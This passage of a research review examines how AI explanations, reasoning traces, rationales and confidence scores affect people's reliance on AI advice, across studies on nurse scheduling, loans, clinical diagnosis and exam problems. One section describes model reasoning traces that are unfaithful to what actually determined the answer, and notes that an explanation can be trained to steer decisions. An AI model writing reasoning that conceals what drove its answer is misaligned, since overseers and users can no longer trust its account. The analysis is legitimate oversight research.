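People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the recommendation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts, to accept or decline an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

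| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, from 1 to 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

When the advice came with an explanation, staff looked more at the advice and less at the plan they were checking, but accepted about as many suggestions. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanation reassured staff, who did not evaluate it as evidence. That may be right, but any extra text will draw some attention and leave a smaller share for the rest of the screen. Staff still spent an average of 104 seconds looking at the plan, down from 124. The experiment did not measure which suggestions were good, so we don't know whether less checking led to worse decisions.

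The same experiment shows why correlations between explainability and trust should be interpreted carefully. Staff ratings of the software's explainability and of their trust in it had a correlation of 0.71 across all the versions they tried, but adding explanations to the suggestions did not significantly change either rating.

Finally, an explanation can make people surer of an answer without making the answer better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the explanation. The study asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a heatmap or a rationale from a language model, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

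| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points and left confidence about the same. The explanation then made participants more confident, with little change in accuracy. No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about it for longer. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, far more often than they were, but they still rejected much of its good advice. The explanations did not correct this under-reliance.

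Cohen and colleagues then gave harder puzzles of this kind to 100 new people in five groups. The group without AI got 25% right. The four groups with AI got between 54% and 61%, and the groups shown explanations did not do significantly better than the group shown only the AI's answer.

### What an ideal reasoner would gain

There is also a theoretical limit to what an explanation can add, even for someone who reads it with perfect care. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this for an ideal reasoner who, like the rational decision-maker in the reliance framework, knows all the relevant frequencies and always makes the decision with the highest expected score. Let *R* be the average score the reasoner reaches with a given set of information. If software computes the explanation from the file and the prediction, then

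*R*(file, prediction, explanation) = *R*(file, prediction)

The explanation cannot raise the best possible score, because the reasoner could work out the explanation from the file and the prediction, and it cannot lower that score, because the reasoner can ignore it.

By the same argument, if the file contains everything the model used, even the prediction is useless to this ideal reasoner. It is useful to a real loan officer, who doesn't know how often self-employed applicants with these debts default and can't work it out from the file in ten minutes. Likewise, an explanation can only help him by making information easier to find or use. The baker's two missed payments, for example, were already in the file, and the line "+6 points" only drew the officer's attention to them.

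This suggests a way to predict where explanations will help. Researchers can estimate how much the best possible use of the available information would improve decisions, then how much of that improvement people already achieve without explanations. In the fake-review task, participants without explanations achieved only about a fifth of it, leaving most of it still to gain. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal's team in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Participants' own decisions already reflected almost all the useful information in most of the explanations. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation and the product. A small trial without explanations would have shown that they were likely to add little.

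Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues think this is too narrow. A notice that the system is often wrong about self-employed applicants doesn't help the officer verify its recommendation about the baker, but it could lead him to make better use of what he knows about her. They are right that verification is not the only way to improve a decision. But most designers who explain a single prediction have verification in mind, and whether it succeeds depends partly on how much work it takes.

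### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice, whereas others had attributed it to a fixed bias. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task or an explanation against the benefit, and they accept the recommendation when checking it isn't worth the effort.

In this invented example, a loan officer earns $4 for each correct decision, and the system is right 75% of the time. Each value in the table is his expected reward minus the price he puts on his own effort. The last column shows the values if the bank doubles the reward to $8.

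| What the officer does | Chance of being right | Cost of effort | Value at $4 | Value at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | 75% | $0 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Works through the whole file | 95% | $2.00 | $1.80 | $5.60 |
| Checks a short explanation | 90% | $0.40 | $3.20 | $6.80 |
| Checks a long explanation | 90% | $1.00 | $2.60 | $6.20 |

When the reward is $4, he will check a short explanation. If the system offers only a long one, he does better to accept the recommendation without reading the explanation, and the bank gains nothing from it. When the reward is $8, even the long explanation is worth checking. If the file is so simple that he can work through it himself for $0.40, doing so is worth $3.40 at the original reward. That is more than he would gain from checking either explanation, so he doesn't need one.

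Vasconcelos tested the account in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the size of the reward all affected over-reliance. Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, reports that people over-relied less when the explanation was simpler than the task and when a correct answer paid more. In an earlier report on 340 people, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult tasks but not in easy ones, which people could do without much effort anyway.

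*You can only verify when you know the answer* (2024) reports the opposite result from an experiment in which 200 people made decisions of widely varying difficulty with feature-based explanations. The explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions, but this benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and they may have increased over-reliance on the hardest ones.

The two results are compatible if "difficult" means different things. Solving a large maze is laborious, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it. A judgement about a person or a loan may be hard because the person making it doesn't know which facts matter, and a list of the facts that most affected the AI's recommendation doesn't supply that knowledge. If the officer has no idea how much a debt burden of 45% should count against a baker, he can't tell whether "+8 points" is too much. The cost-of-checking account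 covers this case too, since he would have to learn to assess loans before he could check the recommendation. Designers therefore can't predict the effect of an explanation from the difficulty of the task alone.

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped a lot in a task where the AI's answers were probably easy to check. They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a language model's rationale got 72.5% right, which was higher than the AI's own accuracy.

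With rationales, people accepted the AI's answers more often and also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They agreed with the AI on 89% of the questions it got right, up from 63%, and found the correct answer on 48% of those it got wrong, up from 28%. The questions contained everything needed to answer them, so a reader could check each step of the rationale against the text. That may be why rationales helped here and not with the visual puzzles. However, each group had only 20 people, and explanations written by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, which ease of checking alone doesn't explain.

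A larger test had a less encouraging result. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 cars using photographs, technical details and advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Half of each group also received written explanations.

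| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all with explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% |

The fullest display raised accuracy by five points because people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice by about 12 points with the simplest display and 13 with the fullest. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would make their decisions worse. Following every recommendation would have given participants 75% accuracy, which is higher than they achieved even with the fullest display.

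When explanations were considered separately, people followed right advice 75% of the time with them, up from 70% without. They rejected wrong advice about as often as before (38%, compared with 40%). That is enough to improve accuracy a little, but Mishra and colleagues could not show that the effect differed between right and wrong advice, so they don't treat it as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

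The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed, but participants treated agreement as a sign that the AI was right. When they could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice more often (80% instead of 71%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25% instead of 38%). Seeing that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent car dealers would have been.

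These displays gave participants more to read without making the price easier to check. An explanation could mention the mileage or a scratched door, but it didn't tell buyers what such a car should cost. Mishra and colleagues similarly distinguish information about how a system reached its advice from evidence about the car. They did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts, so some may have ignored the disagreements and others may have noticed them without knowing what to do.

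### Clinicians and biased advice

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who might lack the knowledge to make use of an explanation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from models deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

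Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them.

The heatmaps for the biased models could highlight areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which in principle should have revealed the bias. They recovered only about two of the eleven points lost (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may have helped a little or not at all, but they did not come close to protecting clinicians from a biased system. The experiment tested image models and a kind of heatmap that was standard at the time, so it does not show how clinicians would respond to a written argument they could check against the patient's notes.

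Mishra and colleagues also review other clinical research, some of which suggests that doctors want evidence they can weigh. Clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, and more detailed output helped less experienced users most. The hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' experiment also liked explanations. Of 49 comments on them, 32 were positive and four were negative. Several people said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but they accepted hardly any more of it.

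## Written rationales and visible reasoning

A language model can turn a table of feature effects, such as a SHAP explanation, into a paragraph of prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite an experiment by David Martens and colleagues in which people found a written version of a SHAP explanation more convincing than the SHAP explanation alone 93% of the time. The written version also helped people understand the AI's reasoning, but it did not change how often they agreed with the AI's decisions.

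How much a loan officer can learn from such a paragraph depends partly on how the software produced it.

### Rationales, traces and summaries

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text so far. If the officer asks for reasons after the system has recommended declining the baker, that text already contains the word "decline". The model continues with what usually follows such a verdict on such a file, which is a list of reasons for declining. These reasons may be the actual causes of the recommendation, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they are.

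A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but it isn't a complete record of how the model reached that answer. Most of the computation happens inside the network and is never written out, and the file may have made "decline" almost certain before the trace began. Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that the reasoning a model writes out is not always faithful to what determined its answer. Suppose the baker's file contains a note that the branch manager has already said no. If the trace discusses only debts and missed payments, but deleting the note changes the recommendation to "approve", the trace left out what decided the case.

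There is also evidence that an answer can be right even when its trace makes no sense to a reader. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several experiments in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. If so, an officer who finds no fault in a trace has learned less about whether the answer is right than he would from a colleague's sound argument.

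A trace summary adds another step, in which a model condenses the trace to a readable length. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries and hide the raw traces. A summary can accurately describe a trace that was itself unfaithful. It may also drop the false starts and doubts, which could be most useful to someone looking for errors.

When software is prompted only to defend a given answer, it has to work backwards from that answer to the reasons. This resembles the motivated reasoning that Kunda described, except that the direction comes from an instruction rather than a wish. A defence of "decline" will open with the baker's debts, while a defence of "approve" will probably open with the nine years in business.

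### Exam problems that readers could not check

Palod and colleagues tested all three kinds of text, along with dual explanations. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and showed each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose the problems so that four of the eight answers were right. The participants had enough schooling to follow an argument about the problems but usually not enough to solve them. They judged whether each answer was right and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

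The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw another model's summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided rationale, with arguments only for the answer, and the fifth saw a dual explanation, with arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the rationales and the dual explanations.

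| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Trace summary | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided rationale | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The third column follows from the other two. Half the answers were right, so the share of correct judgements is the average of the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. For traces, 60.4 = (76.0 + *r*)/2, so people rejected *r* = 44.8% of the wrong answers and accepted 55.2%. In a separate table, Palod and colleagues report slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers, 54.2% for the answer alone and 54.0% for traces.

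Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only dual explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for traces. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by between zero and two points, so people did distinguish the two better. Traces also led to exactly as many correct judgements as dual explanations did. The conclusion fits one-sided rationales better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by four or five points, though they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

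Palod and colleagues define false trust, the measure that gives their paper its title, as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and rationales increased it compared with no explanation, but their table shows the opposite. False trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lower with one-sided rationales (43.9%), traces (41.9%) and dual explanations (40.9%). They attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But the other groups came from the same population, so limited knowledge doesn't explain how an explanation could have increased false trust.

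Traces and dual explanations led to the same overall accuracy, but people did better with traces when the AI was right and with dual explanations when it was wrong. Which format produces more correct judgements therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 75% of the time, about 68% of their judgements would be correct with traces and 64% with dual explanations. With an AI that was right only 25% of the time, the figures would be 53% and 57%. Even with the more accurate AI, a bank might prefer dual explanations if accepting the AI's answer meant making a loan and the bank lost far more from a bad loan than from a missed good one.

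The sample behind these results is small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the advantage of dual explanations over no explanation amounts to six or seven judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about seven points. The 15-point rise for traces is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive at best because there are five groups to compare and each person contributed several judgements. The results tables include no significance tests.

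Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided rationales, even though a model that had played no part in producing the answers wrote them. The figures were 72% for the dual explanations, 64% for the summaries and 57% for the traces.

People's ratings of the traces may explain why the traces helped. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found its trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67% compared with 56%). Perhaps the traces behind wrong answers were harder to follow, and people took this as a warning. People may also have decided first that an answer was wrong and then rated its trace unhelpful.

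### Planted errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well readers catch errors in a model's reasoning by planting them, since in ordinary use nobody knows exactly where the errors are. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning had no errors, and the rest contained an omission (a missing step), a contradiction, or a hallucination (a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description). Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

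| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and hallucinations but missed about 60% of omissions. An omission is harder to spot than a contradiction because the reader has to know that the missing step should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

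A second AI would not be a reliable safeguard. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI models, which caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Prompting the models specifically about missing steps raised detection of omissions to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half of the clean reasoning. Omissions were also the most common of the three types of error in the models' own unaltered reasoning.

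Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system had a correlation of 0.82, and both correlated negatively with reporting an error (−0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust). People who like a verdict may stop checking the reasoning, but noticing a contradiction could also lead people to doubt the verdict. This second effect probably accounts for some of the negative correlation, since agreement was lower where the reasoning contained a contradiction. Careless participants could produce the same pattern by reporting no error and then giving a favorable rating.

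Park and colleagues found that people who missed a planted error rated their agreement (4.08) and trust (3.12) about as highly as people who saw reasoning without one. Those who noticed the error gave lower ratings for agreement (3.30) and trust (1.99). The researchers say they have not shown that agreement reduces attention.

A better test would record people's own verdicts first, then randomly assign the AI to agree or disagree with them. The student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues comes closer to this. People spent less time on suggestions that matched their first answers, but easy cases may have produced both the agreement and the quick decisions.

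Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement and trust barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed reasoning, so these lower averages must also include reasoning without flaws, where reporting an error is a false alarm. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any. The effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that the confident tone also prevented some correct reports.

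### Persuasion without better decisions

The participants in those two experiments had to judge the AI's answer or its reasoning, but in most workplaces people have to make their own decision. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters of them also saw a rationale, which the model had written after its prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationale appeared word by word so that people would not skip it.

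Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral rationale than with the prediction alone, and extreme persuasion added nothing to this, perhaps because the exaggeration put readers off. An ordinary explanation was persuasive enough. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate system more often did not improve accuracy. (Marusich and colleagues did not record first answers, so "following" here means agreement.)

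The share of people who did better than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral rationales, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles. These differences could be due to chance.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among people screening real proposals. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not further improve their decisions.

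Evaluators were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection. Lane and colleagues worry that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. An organisation might never discover these mistakes, since it rarely learns what became of the ideas it rejected.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes a stronger result from a later version of the research: recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with people working alone, but the same recommendations with rationales did not. The review suggests leaving rationales out of screening altogether.

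In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving decisions. The versions differ on whether evaluators who saw rationales still did better than evaluators without AI. Showing that rationales removed a gain requires a direct comparison between the AI groups with and without them. Suppose bare recommendations raised accuracy by 5 points, give or take 4, and recommendations with rationales raised it by 3, give or take 4. Only the first gain would be statistically distinguishable from zero, yet the 2-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

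### Reasons that readers can check

Some kinds of text do seem to help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affected people's reliance on a model's answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

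A reader can check a source, and can notice an inconsistency without knowing anything about the subject. If a rationale says that the baker has always paid on time and later mentions two missed payments, the officer knows before opening the file that one of the statements is false. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that contradictions were far easier to notice than omissions. Training a model to write more consistently could therefore remove a useful warning without making the model more accurate.

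Reasons specific to the question may also help. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first system reasoned correctly but got the sum wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The second answered nitrogen. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can tell which explanation is right. The team kept its original answer of nitrogen.

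Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams give up wrong answers 12% more often. The systems came from different builders and nobody assigned the clues at random, so the better systems may simply have cited more of them. Players' trust was also a poor guide to quality because it depended on features such as quotations, while coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that an answer was right.

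Agreement from an AI system could also mislead the players. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team did not adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The teams also had a good reason to keep their answer, since a second opinion that agrees is usually some evidence of being right.

A rationale may be easy to check in one task and almost impossible in another. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, rationales helped people catch the AI's errors on logic questions. On visual puzzles, people with rationales recovered from only 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any display, although the differences between displays were not quite statistically significant.

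The layout of reasoning may also affect how well people check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people six formats of reasoning by GPT-5 on arithmetic, factual and logical problems. All the unaltered versions reached the right answer. For one task, the researchers planted one error in some versions and asked participants to find it. On a separate problem, participants rated how much they would rely on the reasoning.

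| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located | Reliance rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority vote of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
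| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, had the second-highest reliance rating, but participants located only 57% of the errors in it. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on every measure except popularity. Participants most often named ordered subproblems as the best format for locating errors. They located 90% of the errors in that format but also saw errors in a fifth of the correct versions.

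A company that chose a format by asking its users would probably have picked the plan. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Each participant searched for errors in only one problem, and some of the versions they saw were altered, so each false-alarm rate is probably based on about 25 judgements. The gap between the best and worst formats would then be about three false alarms.

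### Training explanations on people's decisions

Companies often train language models to write answers that people rate highly, which may reward explanations that sound good. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on what readers decided after seeing an explanation. The readers judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. They saw no recommendation, only hints that began "Look for" and pointed to features of the text.

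The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who used hints from leading language models to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. Although the models were good at this task, the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 61% of the human texts and only 41% of the AI texts. The hints tended to list signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the text.

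Shu and colleagues then trained a simulator to estimate *q*, the probability that a reader who sees a given text and set of hints will answer correctly. A language model wrote eight sets of hints for each text, and each set received a reward of log *q*, minus penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model. The logarithm makes gains in *q* count for more when *q* is low. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

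In a new experiment, readers with the trained hints were right 63.8% of the time, at least eight percentage points better than with any alternative, including hints from a model trained on people's preferences. When the task was to guess the party behind a political speech, readers with the trained hints were right 61.7% of the time, more than ten points better than readers with hints from an untrained model.

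This is one of the few clear gains from changing only the explanation, but it doesn't show that readers became better at evaluating evidence. The training rewards any wording that leads people to the right answer, so the hints may work by implying which answer to choose. Language models could already detect AI-written text well, so just showing readers the model's verdict might have helped them more. The method also doesn't depend on the answer being right. If a bank rewarded the model whenever officers approved a loan, the same training would produce explanations that made them approve more loans.

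## Confidence cues

The loan officer can use a confidence cue more quickly than a rationale, which takes time and some knowledge of lending to examine. If the screen shows "decline, 75% confident", he can see whether the recommendation needs a closer look, provided the number is a good guide to when the system is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80% of the answers scored at 80% should be right. But a calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

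Suppose three systems make identical recommendations on 100 loan files and differ only in the confidence scores they display. The recommendations are right on 45 of the 50 easy files and 30 of the 50 hard ones.

| System | Score on easy files (90% right) | Score on hard files (60% right) | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 |
| C | 99% | 80% | 0.145 | 0.70 |

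The measures in the last two columns come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). For the calibration error, one groups the answers by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

calibration error = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) × |average score in group *m* − share right in group *m*|

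For system C this is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.145. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

System A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer a score of 75%, and 75 of its 100 answers are right. But since the score never changes, the officer can't use it to decide which files to check, however much experience he has with the system. System C's scores are too high, but he could learn from experience that answers it scores at 80% are right only 60% of the time, and then use it as well as he would use B.

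### Where the score comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the ways of getting a confidence score from a language model into three groups. The first uses token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. These measure how predictable the wording was, not whether the answer is true. For example, a model might split its probability between "decline" and "reject", although the officer would treat them as the same advice. The second method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This takes more computation, and a mistake the model makes every time will look like certainty. The third is self-report, in which the model is prompted to state how confident it is.

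A model's self-reported confidence ratings can be badly overconfident. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 450 short stories about objects hidden in boxes. In 300 of them, the clues did not settle where the object was. The model still expressed certainty in 14% of these when it answered in words and could write "might", and in 27% when it could answer "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it expressed certainty in 80%, even though any rating below 5 counted as uncertain.

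Mazzaccara and colleagues then strengthened twenty internal features of the model that were linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 answers that were overconfident in their wording, but only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings. In this model, then, the ratings had little connection with whatever produced the verbal hedges. They tested the model with its reasoning switched off, and they note that larger models and written reasoning reduce overconfidence.

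Asking a model to divide its belief among the possible answers can give a better-calibrated measure of confidence than its token probabilities. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), an AI had to pick the puzzle piece that a person was describing. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time, a calibration error of 0.44. When the researchers separately asked the model to divide its belief among all the candidate pieces, the error fell to 0.15, with an AUC of 0.65. Perhaps dividing 100% among several candidates makes the model compare them, whereas it tends to give a high number when asked for only one.

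Even this score largely missed one source of error. The models' reported uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague but barely changed when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, even though this raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Similarly, a bank might find that a model's reported uncertainty rises for a file with little information but not for a full one that closely resembles a different kind of case.

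### When a cue can improve decisions

The officer can use a good confidence score to identify which recommendations are likely to be wrong. This helps only if he judges those files more accurately than the system does.

System B is right on 90% of easy files and 60% of hard ones. One officer working alone is right on 80% of the easy files and 50% of the hard ones, so he should follow the system on every file and gains nothing from the score. A colleague is right on only 60% of the easy files but on 70% of the hard ones, because she knows small businesses well. Both officers are right 65% of the time overall, but only she is better than the system on hard files. If she follows the system on the easy files and her own judgment on the hard ones, she gets 80 of 100 files right (45 of 50 easy and 35 of 50 hard), compared with 75 if she always follows the system.

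The best-known case of a cue that failed this condition comes from a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, in which people predicted others' incomes with the help of an AI that showed its confidence. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, report that people followed the AI more often when its confidence was higher, but that the scores did not measurably improve accuracy. Trust had become calibrated case by case, as designers hoped. But Poelitz and colleagues explain that people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so they had no better answer to use instead.

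Steyvers and colleagues found the same limit with language models. They asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. Participants saw each answer and the model's explanation, but not its token probabilities. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUC of 0.75 to 0.78), while participants' estimates did only slightly better than chance (0.59 to 0.60). Participants also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

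Longer explanations made the overestimation worse. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed the wording closely, but it also rose with length. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

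The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, to simulate a model that hedges when it should. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell when to doubt the model, but most didn't know enough physics or law to answer without it.

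### Hedges

A confidence cue can prompt someone who doesn't know an answer to look it up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 Americans who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

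The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| Group | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |
| No AI | 77.9% | – | 64.7% | – |

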